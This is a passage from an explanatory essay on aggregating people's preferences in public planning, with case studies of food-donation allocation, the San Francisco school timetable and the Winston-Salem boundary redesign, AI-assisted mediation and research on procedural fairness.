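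Later work has looked for better compromises. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2024), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, designed a truthful rule that limits how far any project's funding can differ from the mean of the proposals. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) still describes overall agreement, proportionality and truthfulness as goals that often conflict.

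These rules are truthful only for people who want the final shares to be close to their own. That assumption is reasonable for a budget but less so for weights, because residents have to live with the timetable that the weights select. Suppose a resident has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their favourite timetable is Budget. Group weights of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20 are very close to these but select Express, while weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are much further away but select Budget. This resident could have a reason to exaggerate even under a rule that is truthful for budgets.

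### Trade-off rates that contradict each other

The council could ask for trade-off rates instead of weights. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman proposed that a whole society do this, deciding together how many bags of landfill rubbish are as bad as a gallon of petrol. Taking the median of each rate causes a different problem, which *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with three voters.

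| | Gallons of petrol as bad as clearing one unit of forest | Bags of rubbish as bad as one gallon of petrol | Bags of rubbish as bad as clearing one unit of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's figures are consistent, since the first two multiply to give the third, but the medians aren't, because 200 × 2 is 400, not 300. A council that used all three medians could make clearing a forest look better or worse depending on whether it converted the damage directly or through petrol.

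One remedy is to choose the consistent set of rates with the smallest total difference from everyone's answers. This gives 200, 1.5 and 300, because changing a large number by a given percentage adds more to the total difference than changing a small one by the same percentage. But if forest is measured in much smaller units, the two large numbers become smaller than the third, and the rate between petrol and rubbish changes from 1.5 to 2, even though that rate doesn't involve forest.

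Conitzer and colleagues therefore measure differences between logarithms, which depend on ratios instead of absolute amounts. They proved that this is the only rule of its kind that is unaffected by the choice of units and picks the median when there are just two activities. The rule can produce ties. In the example, (200, 1.5, 300), (150, 2, 300) and (200, 2, 400) tie, among others, because each departs from the medians by the same ratio. They left open how far voters could gain by misreporting their rates.

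### Letting models vote on food donations

All these methods combine people's numbers once, before anyone uses them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead built a computer model of each participant's judgements and had the models vote on every new decision.

They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that matches surplus food from shops with organisations that can use it, and asks volunteers to deliver it. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and staff often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and the nonprofit wanted everyone involved to help decide how to balance serving those areas against keeping drives short.

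Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last delivery. From the answers, a program estimated a weight for each factor, much as in a choice experiment. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the fifteen who completed all the sessions and chose between their own rule and the program's model, ten preferred the program's model.

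On 50 new questions, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of people's answers on average, and the hand-written rules 78 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between people. One volunteer's learned model was right 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the rule that volunteer wrote was right 80 per cent of the time. The method of asking also affected people's answers. A staff member favoured poorer areas when writing a rule, but paid more attention to travel time when comparing organisations in pairs.

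When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, so the researchers weighted the models' votes by role, using the average of the shares participants proposed.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
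| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

A staff member therefore had about eight times as many votes as a donor. The program shows a human dispatcher the 12 organisations with the most points, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. These 12 often didn't include any group's favourite. This is typical of the Borda rule, which rewards options that many voters rank fairly high.

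The researchers tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. Inequality between recipient organisations, measured by a Gini index from 0 to 100, fell from 68 under the staff's real decisions to 42 under the system's. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These are good results, but they came from a simulation in which no volunteer could turn down a trip. They also don't show that the voting caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower index of 32, and a simple formula based on poverty, distance and the date of the last delivery might have done as well as the 23 models. The participants also agreed on a good deal from the start, since everyone gave priority to poorer areas and they differed mainly in how strongly.

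### From food donations to digital representatives

Much of the later work is still theory or proposal. A research group at the University of Texas at Austin says on its undated *Current Projects* page that it is exploring ways to scale up the method with an international food rescue organisation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of Borda vote for governing AI systems assembled from many people's models, but doesn't implement it. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei train a separate model for each group with a stake in a decision, such as a loan, and offer several rules for combining the models, including Nash's. Their framework assumes that somebody has already found out what each group wants.

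Language models could make such representatives easier to build. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins" that represent citizens' political preferences. According to the thesis, we can check one person's twin against what that person says, but a twin for a whole party has to combine different views without erasing them.

Better software won't help if a person's answers aren't stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people about kidney allocation in several sessions, and models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) argues that combined preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are wrong. People can also mislead the AI that represents them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in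 Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses how members of a group might choose strategically what to reveal to an AI that negotiates or votes for them, which means they could exaggerate in their training answers instead of in the vote.

### Asking people about the objective itself

In all these systems, people express preferences about plans or weights, but someone else chooses the formula that combines them. Shirali and colleagues let people influence the formula too. Each person reports how strongly they dislike being behind or ahead of others. The planner then maximises total satisfaction, counting that dislike the same way as in the comparison of the Gentle and Sharp timetables.

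Suppose two villages share ten hours of evening bus service. Hill gets 1 point of benefit from each hour and Dale gets 0.9. The ordinary total is highest, at 10 points, when Hill gets all ten hours. Now suppose each village loses 0.3 points for every point it is behind the other and 0.2 for every point it is ahead. Each point of difference then lowers the total by 0.5, so giving Hill all ten hours yields only 5. The best division now gives Hill 4.7 hours and Dale 5.3, and each village gets about 4.74 points. Compared with giving Hill everything, the ordinary total falls by about 5 per cent, from 10 to 9.47, while the total that counts the villages' dislike of inequality rises from 5 to 9.47.

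Shirali and colleagues proved that the gain can be any number of times larger than the loss. This happens when people benefit almost equally, because sharing then involves very little loss. But Hill's benefit falls by more than half, and Hill may not think its mild dislike of inequality justified this.

The method also gives people a new way to exaggerate. If Dale got only 0.3 points from each hour, the formula would give all ten hours to Hill. By claiming to lose 0.35 points, instead of its true 0.3, for each point it is behind Hill, Dale could change the result to 2.3 points each, and the combined benefit would fall from 10 points to 4.6. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest reports, but their main results assume that the planner knows people's true preferences.

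### Whose weights count

Before using any of these rules, the council has to decide who takes part and how much each person counts. Equal weights are the usual choice. They treat people as equals, are easy to explain and leave little room for manipulation. If influence depended on how much people had at stake, everyone would have a reason to overstate their stake, and whoever measured the stakes would have a great deal of power.

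The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Suppose a new timetable saves 900 residents one minute each and adds 20 minutes to the journeys of 100 others. With equal votes, it passes by 900 to 100. If each resident has one vote for every minute they stand to gain or lose, it fails by 2,000 to 900, consistent with the 1,100 minutes it would add to journeys overall.

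Whether stakes need extra weight depends on what the council is adding up. If it adds up minutes, the figures already include the stakes, and multiplying by them again would count each of the 100 residents 400 times as much as one of the 900. If it averages people's weights on objectives, the average leaves out the stakes, because each person's weights add up to 1 whether they take the bus twice a day or twice a year.

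People may also deserve influence for what they know or contribute. The participants in *WeBuildAI* gave staff the most votes because staff ran the service and understood all of it. Even the donors ranked their own group last or joint last. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* mentions that a system could weight votes by how much each person's model contributes. This would reward people for taking part, but give no influence to those who are affected by the result and had nothing to contribute.

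A community can vote on such questions first. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing out public money, residents decide online how much of the budget follows individual votes and how much depends on broader areas of impact. They also weight those areas before the calculation runs. But somebody still has to decide who may vote on the rules and how much each of their votes counts.

Who takes part can matter more than whether their votes are equal. Lee and colleagues didn't recruit any of the people who eat the donated food. These people rarely knew how it reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The group that arguably had the most at stake therefore had no votes, and changing the other four groups' shares of the vote wouldn't have given it any.

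## Negotiating over options instead of weights

People can accept the same plan for different reasons. The two councillors with opposite weights for savings and access could both accept plan Z, which scored 0.45 for each of them. They can do so without agreeing on how much savings matter, as long as each prefers Z to what happens if they don't reach a deal.

Reacting to a plan is also easier than stating a weight. A parent knows at once that a 7:15 start won't work, but may have no idea whether punctuality deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.3. However, a council that has agreed only on a plan has to negotiate again the next year, whereas with agreed weights planners can score the new plans straight away.

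### Trading one issue for another

Suppose a group of parents and a group of factory workers are negotiating over how many of the town's morning buses go past the school instead of straight to the factory, how many spare service hours go to afternoons instead of late evenings, and where to put a new bus stop on the road between the school and the factory. The two groups want opposite things on all three issues. Each group divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it values getting its way completely on each one. Getting half its way on an issue earns half that issue's points.

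| Issue | Parents | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning buses | 50 | 10 |
| Spare service hours | 20 | 60 |
| Position of the stop | 30 | 30 |

Splitting every issue evenly gives each group 50 points. But the parents care most about the mornings and the workers about the late evenings. If the parents get all the morning buses, the workers get all the spare hours, and the stop goes halfway between the school and the factory, the parents have 50 + 15 = 65 points and the workers have 60 + 15 = 75. Putting the stop two-thirds of the way from the factory to the school instead gives both groups 70. If neither group gets any points without a deal, this is also the Nash solution.

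Negotiators call such an exchange logrolling. It works because the groups have different priorities, which averaging their weights would hide. The average weights here are 30, 40 and 30, which show that the spare hours matter most overall but not which group should get them.

To find the trade, the groups have to learn each other's priorities, but each has a reason to hide its own. If the workers pretend that the morning buses matter a lot to them, they can demand the stop in return for giving the buses up. Often nobody looks for a trade at all. The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found in 1990 that most negotiators start by assuming the other side cares most about the same issues as they do.

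A trade can also hurt people who aren't part of the negotiation. This one moves every spare hour to the late evening, so pensioners who wanted more afternoon buses get no extra ones.

### One draft for everybody to criticise

A mediator can find such trades without asking anyone for points. In the single negotiating text method, the mediator writes a draft agreement, asks each party only what is wrong with it, then revises it and asks again. Nobody has to accept anything until the mediator can't improve the draft any further, and then each party says yes or no to it. American mediators used this method between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, and Roger Fisher and William Ury recount in *Getting to Yes* that it took about 23 drafts in 13 days.

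In the town, a first draft might meet halfway on every issue. The parents would complain that half the morning buses miss the school, and the workers that the last bus leaves too early. A second draft that gives the parents their morning buses and the workers a later last bus raises the scores from 50 each to 65 and 75, so both groups should welcome it. Moving the stop towards the school is harder to justify to the workers, because they would lose 5 points. The method is good for finding changes that help everybody, but not especially useful for deciding how to divide the gains.

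The mediator therefore has some power over the result. If the first draft had put the stop beside the factory, the same trade would have given the parents 50 points and the workers 90, and the workers would have had no reason to move the stop.

### Paying the people who lose

Sometimes no plan is better for everyone, but the winners from one plan gain enough to compensate the losers. Suppose a new timetable is worth £20 a year to each of 900 residents and costs each of 100 others the equivalent of £80. The winners gain £18,000 in total and the losers lose £8,000. If each winner pays £9 more in fares, the council collects £8,100, which is enough to give every loser £80. Each winner is still £11 better off.

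Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The timetable passes this test even if the council never pays anyone, but the losers are unlikely to find that persuasive. If the council does pay, it has to work out who lost and how much, and people who expect to be paid have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

Money can also make a plan less acceptable. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25 per cent. One explanation is that people who would have accepted the store as a civic duty felt they were being bribed. Compensation that deals with the harm itself, such as a free after-school club for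 children whose school day now ends at two o'clock, may cause less offence.

### Why more parties make agreement harder

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and each group would accept half of them, independently of the others. Two groups would both accept about 250 plans, five groups would all accept about 31, and ten groups only about one. The overlap would be larger if the groups had similar interests and smaller if their interests were opposed. But the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out that giving another party a veto can never add to the changes that everyone will accept.

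If the parties can't agree, the status quo continues, which suits whoever already has the best service. The last group to agree can also demand a large concession, because its refusal would waste the others' efforts. A majority vote prevents one group from holding out like this, but it lets a majority trade favours at everyone else's expense. A council could instead reserve vetoes for serious harm, such as a child losing access to medical care, and settle the rest by vote.

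### Letting people change the problem

When there are millions of possible plans, the parties need help finding even one worth discussing. Interactive optimisation uses a computer for this. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Zhen Lian, who worked on San Francisco's school timetable, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which policymakers know the objectives and constraints but can't compute a solution, while researchers can compute one but don't know the policy context. The remedy combines a fast algorithm, a large set of varied plans that are all nearly optimal, and a tool for exploring them.

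The computer first solves the problem with the goals people have stated so far. Suppose the cheapest school timetable costs $30 million. The computer then looks for others that cost at most, say, $31 million and differ from it as much as possible, for example in how many schools start at a different time. Without this step, it might return 20 timetables that are almost identical.

People look at the plans and object. A principal might say that one school can't open before 8:00 because its pupils come from across the city. The planners add this as a constraint and solve again. If the cheapest timetable now costs $30.2 million, everyone can see that the request adds $200,000 a year and decide whether it is worth that. The group repeats these steps until it finds a plan it can accept.

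It may instead find that no plan satisfies all the constraints. Researchers at Stanford University had this problem when they helped San Francisco's school district design zones within which families could choose a school. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo report in *Optimization Meets Participation* that no map could meet the district's ideal constraints, such as exact racial balance among zones. People also couldn't say in advance how strict each constraint should be, and they could disagree about which to relax.

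Seeing maps made the choice between diversity and distance more concrete. In the researchers' simulations, only maps with six or seven large zones both reduced the number of high-poverty schools and lowered the share of those schools' students who came from historically underserved groups. A map with 18 small zones put many more children in a school within half a mile of home. The group still has to choose, but it can do so by comparing maps.

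The order of requests can also matter. If officials treat early constraints as settled, the people who speak first get what they want because officials reject later requests that conflict with theirs as impossible. Planners can avoid this by keeping every constraint open to change and showing which ones conflict.

### San Francisco's new school timetable

Before the pandemic, schools in San Francisco started at 18 or 19 different times, depending on the account. In 2019 California passed Senate Bill 328, which barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) had until July 2022 to comply.

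In December 2020 the district's chief of operations asked Arthur Delarue for help, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. Delarue and Sébastien Martin had helped build Boston's model, and Lian joined them. The schools were teaching online and planned to reopen fully in autumn 2021, so the district could change the timetable while families were already rearranging their days.

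The researchers replaced Boston's detailed estimate of bus costs with a much simpler approximation. They aimed for timetables that were good enough and wouldn't ruin the transport budget, instead of the best possible one. The program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. At 30 seconds per run, a two-hour meeting has time for 240 runs instead of four.

The researchers produced a few thousand good timetables, out of more than 10²⁴ possible ones, and put them in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to add constraints, and the spreadsheet showed the best timetables that remained. This let officials test an idea without waiting for the researchers to answer. In the researchers' model of how the two teams work together, reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster.

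By April 2021 the district had chosen its timetable. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and the 50-minute gaps would let one bus serve three schools in a morning. The timetable also lined up the finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that their teachers could train together.

The new timetable began in August 2021. The researchers' paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that it covered 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year, and UVA Darden puts the saving at nearly $5.5 million. But SFUSD (2021) expected to save about $3 million a year, and its spokesperson repeated that figure a year later in Piedmont Exedra's *Later start times present new challenges for school leaders*. The timetable clearly saved money, but how much is uncertain.

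### What families thought a year later

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff about the change. The published paper refers to a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives nearly 28,000. A student poster by Shrey Patel, who analysed the answers, lists 6,304 responses. Most likely, the district invited about 27,000 people and 6,304 replied, a response rate of about 23 per cent. This fits the rates in Patel's *Surprise?*, which ranged from under 10 per cent at some schools to almost 50 per cent at others. Of the respondents, 531 left the satisfaction question blank, so the average comes from 5,773 people.

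Satisfaction averaged 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly better than neutral. The researchers report that a majority approved of the changes. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether a family's school got the start time the family wanted.

| Start time the parents got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

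If these three groups include everyone who gave a score, an overall average of 3.26 means that between about 39 and 63 per cent of them got their first choice. Parents who got their second choice gave below-neutral scores on average. A compromise that gave every family its second choice might therefore score worse than the real timetable, although people might mind a second choice less if nobody else had got their first.

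Patel also found differences between racial groups, with averages of 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. Reweighting the answers to match the district's population changed the overall average by at most 0.04, but it couldn't show what people who didn't reply thought.

The survey also left out high school families, whose children the state law was meant to help. SFUSD (2022) invited only families and staff at elementary and K-8 schools, which teach children up to about age 14. The survey did not measure satisfaction with the old times, so the average of 3.26 could be an improvement or a decline.

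### What else differed from Boston

The state required San Francisco to change its high schools' hours, whatever families thought. In Boston, opponents could hope to keep the old timetable, and they succeeded. The pandemic had also disrupted routines in San Francisco, where schools hadn't used their old hours for more than a year, so families had less to lose from a change.

The changes in San Francisco were also smaller than those planned in Boston. Of the 127 schools in the San Francisco district's announcement, 79 (62 per cent) changed their start time, compared with 84 per cent under Boston's plan. Fifteen of the San Francisco schools moved by an hour or more. The old times there ran from about 7:40 to 9:30, so no school could move by as much as two hours, whereas 17 schools in Boston would have.

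Longer notice doesn't explain San Francisco's success, because the city announced its timetable less than three months before the start of the school year, while Boston would have given families about nine months. This counts in the spreadsheet's favour, but with only two cities and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much it contributed.

Sanganeria (2026), in *Do Later School Start Times Help California Students?*, reports that most other districts in California had no consultants to help them, and that some found the change too hard and too expensive. The article describes a working paper by Osea Giuntella and other researchers, who found that the law raised the share of students sleeping at least eight hours by 13 per cent across the state. That benefit came from the law and doesn't show that interactive optimisation works, although the tool may have made the law cheaper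 to follow.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) have since tested whether a chatbot could replace the spreadsheet, in *Let's Have a Conversation*. They used a smaller version of the problem, with ten San Francisco schools and three start times, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. In nearly 3,500 conversations, these simulated people described their wishes in ordinary language and reacted to the chatbot's proposals. They ended with the best timetable by their own formula 65 per cent of the time. After a single exchange, the figure was 17 per cent, even when they tried to explain everything at the start.

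This result supports the idea that people should react to proposals instead of specifying everything they want in advance. But real parents may change their minds or misunderstand a proposal in ways that the simulated ones didn't. Each conversation also served only one person, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot could help a group that disagrees.

### New school boundaries in North Carolina

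A project in Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools (WS/FCS), a district with more than 50,000 students, used both weights and concrete options. For about 30 years, the district hadn't properly updated the boundaries that assign addresses to schools. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that redraws 67 boundaries at once. It is designed to shorten journeys, mix richer and poorer students, keep classmates together when they change schools, and make each zone compact.

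More than 8,400 people answered a survey about what matters most when deciding which school a student should attend. The researchers used the answers to give each school its own weights for distance, mixing and keeping classmates together. Each weight was the share of the school's respondents who ranked that objective first among the three. More than half of the respondents were white, compared with about a third of students, so the researchers adjusted for race.

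These weights made almost no difference. The table shows the results for elementary schools. The segregation index runs from 0, when every school has the same proportion of poorer students, to 1, when poorer students never share a school with other students.

| Boundaries | Average drive (miles) | Segregation index | Routes from one school to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2.20 | 0.62 | 59 |
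| Equal weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 63 |
| Survey weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 65 |

Geography was probably one reason. Respondents from schools with many poorer students often cared most about mixing, but many of those schools are close together in the city centre, so the program couldn't mix their students with richer ones without long journeys, whatever weight it gave to mixing. The formula left out schools' academic performance, the survey's most popular answer, because the researchers thought the district could change it by other means.

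A reaction to a draft map changed the program more directly. A member of the district's staff asked whether the new boundaries could improve journeys and mixing without splitting more groups of classmates. The researchers added this limit on splitting as a constraint and used it in two of the three maps that the district published for comment. The third map concentrated on mixing and showed how much change that would take. A similar map in the researchers' tests cut the segregation index for middle schools from 0.57 to 0.41, but assigned almost a third of middle-school students to a different school.

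The district revised the maps after hearing from more than 18,200 people. By late 2025, according to WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up*, the proposal moved 11.7 per cent of student addresses, shortened the average bus route by 1.19 miles, cut the splitting of classmates by 31 per cent and improved socioeconomic diversity by 5.1 per cent.

In May 2026 the school board voted six to three to approve new boundaries for the 2027-28 school year. *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some members doubted the district could manage such a change while recovering from a financial crisis. Frank Pantano, a district official and one of the framework's authors, replied that the old boundaries already required extra routes and drivers. The district plans to review the new boundaries at least every five years.

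Students can stay at their current school if their families provide transport. This protects many of them from a loss they would resent, but it helps least where parents have no car or start work early. Families have until 1 November 2026 to choose (Montgomery, 2026, *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families*). Seven new members join the board in December (Diaz, 2026, *Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board*), so a largely different board will be in charge when the boundaries take effect.

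### Giving the public the government's problem

Boston and Winston-Salem asked people about start times or priorities one at a time. In participatory value evaluation, a method from the Netherlands, participants solve the whole problem. Each participant sees a list of possible measures, the expected effects of each, and a limit such as a budget, and chooses a package that stays within the limit. Researchers then use these choices to estimate how much people value each effect, much as in a choice experiment, so participants never have to state a weight.

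In spring 2020 Niek Mouter and colleagues used the method to ask about 30,000 people in the Netherlands which of eight lockdown rules the government should relax. Participants saw estimates of each change's effects, including those on deaths and pressure in hospitals. Their choices implied that preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 was worth as much as preventing 168 among people over 70. Many wanted to reopen businesses such as hairdressers. Participants tended to reject exemptions for particular groups, which they thought would divide the country.

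Four-fifths of the participants called it a good way to involve citizens. But most had joined through an open invitation, so people who dislike long online questionnaires or struggle to read them had little influence on that figure. The organisers also chose the eight options and supplied the estimates. Participants who wanted another option or thought the estimates were wrong could say so in a comment, but couldn't express this through their choices.

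### Polling people after they have talked

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material and invite them to meet for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts from different sides, then answer the same survey again.

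Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas used deliberative polling to plan their future power supply, balancing cost, reliability and pollution. Each company brought together roughly 200 customers. Averaged over the eight polls, the share willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The companies then invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more renewable energy, although the polls were one of several influences.

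The main objection is that a few hundred people changed their minds and millions of others didn't. A customer who never attended may see only a higher bill. Attendance is uneven even when invitations are random, because some people work at weekends, care for relatives or don't feel comfortable speaking in a group. Organisers can pay expenses, provide childcare and compare those who came with those who refused. But the organisers also choose the briefing material, so people who distrust them may distrust the result.

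### AI systems that draft a common position

Small groups are expensive to run because each one needs a moderator. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that produces something like a single negotiating text. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether the voting age should be lower. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group. The members rank these drafts, criticise the winning one, and receive a revised version.

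The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time and rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while keeping the majority's position. The researchers repeated the result with a group chosen to resemble the British population.

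The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI would outperform an experienced mediator. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a bus timetable, because a statement can be vague, but a timetable has to give exact times. The group members never spoke to each other, and people who struggle to put their opinions in writing would be at a disadvantage.

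In a method called generative social choice, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues used a language model to write five statements, rather than one, that together represented people's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 people who then judged the result, 93 said one of the statements captured their opinion mostly or perfectly. The statements give a council a better picture of the disagreement, but the council still has to choose a policy.

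A school district tried a related idea while redrawing its boundaries in 2025. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes StorySharer, a website of stories that people and AI put together from residents' comments. It appeared beside the proposed maps so families could read how the changes might affect others. Readers could rate each story for relatability, understanding, respect and trust. But the site didn't record whether readers were parents, students or staff, so a high trust rating doesn't show which of these groups trusted the story.

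## Checking whether the people affected accept the result as fair

Asking residents whether they "support" a plan can mix up several judgements. A mother might agree that teenagers should start school later and think that the district listened to everybody, but still find a 7:15 start impossible for her own six-year-old. She might then put up with the new time or fight it. A useful survey asks separately about the plan's aim, how the decision was made, how the plan affects the respondent's family, and what the respondent will do about it.

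| What to measure | Example of a question | When people can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the principles | Should teenagers start later, even if some younger children start earlier? | Before there is a plan |
| Judgement of the procedure | Did people like you have a fair chance to influence the decision? | After the consultation |
| Judgement of one's own outcome | How would a 7:15 start affect your household? | Once people know their own result |
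| Willingness to live with the decision | If the district adopts this timetable, will you go along with it or try to change it? | Once people know the whole plan |

People can obey a decision without accepting it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on fair procedures, describes a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. Those who trusted the officials and felt fairly treated were much more likely to accept the outcome, but only slightly more likely to comply with it, perhaps because people also comply out of fear of punishment. Similarly, a family that brings its child to school at 7:15 every morning may do so only because the law requires attendance.

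### Agreeing before the results are known

Suppose a new timetable improves mornings by 2 points for nine families in ten and makes them 8 points worse for the tenth. Before anyone knows which families will lose, each family's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point, so they all have a reason to support the plan. After the announcement, the losing families know who they are, and they can oppose the timetable without having changed their principles, as many Boston parents did.

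It is fair to say that the losing families agreed to take the risk only if they knew the odds, and a consultation about broad goals doesn't give them that information.

People also judge procedures differently before and after they know the result. MacCoun cites a 1999 study by Tom Tyler, Yuen Huo and Allan Lind in which people first preferred the procedures that seemed likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged a procedure by how well they had been treated. Either view could be distorted, so planners should ask people both before and after they know the result.

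### Why people care about the procedure

In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of court cases by sending smaller car accident claims to arbitration, a short hearing with a ruling that either side could reject. According to MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 per cent of cases. Officials had expected the hearings to replace trials. People on both sides said that telling their story mattered more than winning or saving money.

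The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began to study such preferences in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which means control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Someone who bargains has both, while someone who argues a case before a judge has control only over the process. Most of the American students in their studies thought it fairest for each side to present its case to a neutral third party. Thibaut and Walker proposed that people want to influence the process because it helps them get a good result.

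Lind and Tyler later argued that people also see a procedure as a sign of their standing in the community, and so look for neutrality, trustworthy officials and respectful treatment even when these won't change the result.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. It should treat people consistently, keep out the decision-makers' biases, use accurate information, allow people to correct mistakes, represent everyone affected and meet ordinary ethical standards. A council can check some of these without a survey. For example, if the journey times it uses are wrong and residents have no way to correct them, the procedure fails on accuracy and correction.

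In an experiment published in 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say even if it changes nothing. An experimenter set students a work target. One group had no chance to comment. A second group heard a demanding provisional target, gave their views and then got an easier one. A third group was told that the target was final, was allowed to comment anyway, and then heard the same target again.

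Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, but they had also won an easier target, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking from the effect of succeeding. The third group's ratings are easier to interpret because these students gained nothing by commenting. They still rated the procedure as significantly fairer than students who had no say did, and they felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them the decision was final.

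### When the procedure is fair but the result is bad

Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld's review of 45 studies found that the fairness of a procedure usually matters more to people who get a bad result than to people who get a good one. These invented acceptance scores, out of 10, illustrate the pattern.

| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 9 | 8 | 1 |
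| Bad result | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A fair procedure raises the losers' score by three points and the winners' by one. But the losers still score 5, lower than winners who went through an unfair procedure.

Experiments on public policy suggest that people's acceptance of a decision often depends more on the result than on the procedure. In the two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Researchers in Sweden gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class decided. In these classes and in similar tests with written scenarios, getting the preferred result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Losers also tended to rate the same procedure as less fair than winners did.

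Some evidence from courts seems to point the other way. MacCoun reports that people's decisions to accept an arbitration award depended more on how fair they thought the hearing was than on the size of the award. But a generous award can make a hearing seem fairer, so the fairness ratings may partly reflect the size of the award. Findings about disputes between two people also may not apply to a policy that affects a whole town.

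Procedure may count for even less when people have strong moral convictions about the result. In studies by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial was. Parents who believe a timetable puts their child in danger may likewise think it unfair even after a well-run consultation.

### Winning consent to an unjust result

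If people value being heard even when it doesn't change the outcome, officials can use hearings to get them to accept a bad deal. MacCoun tells of a woman whose lawyer had negotiated a settlement but feared she would reject it because she wanted her day in court. She agreed to the settlement after the judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair.

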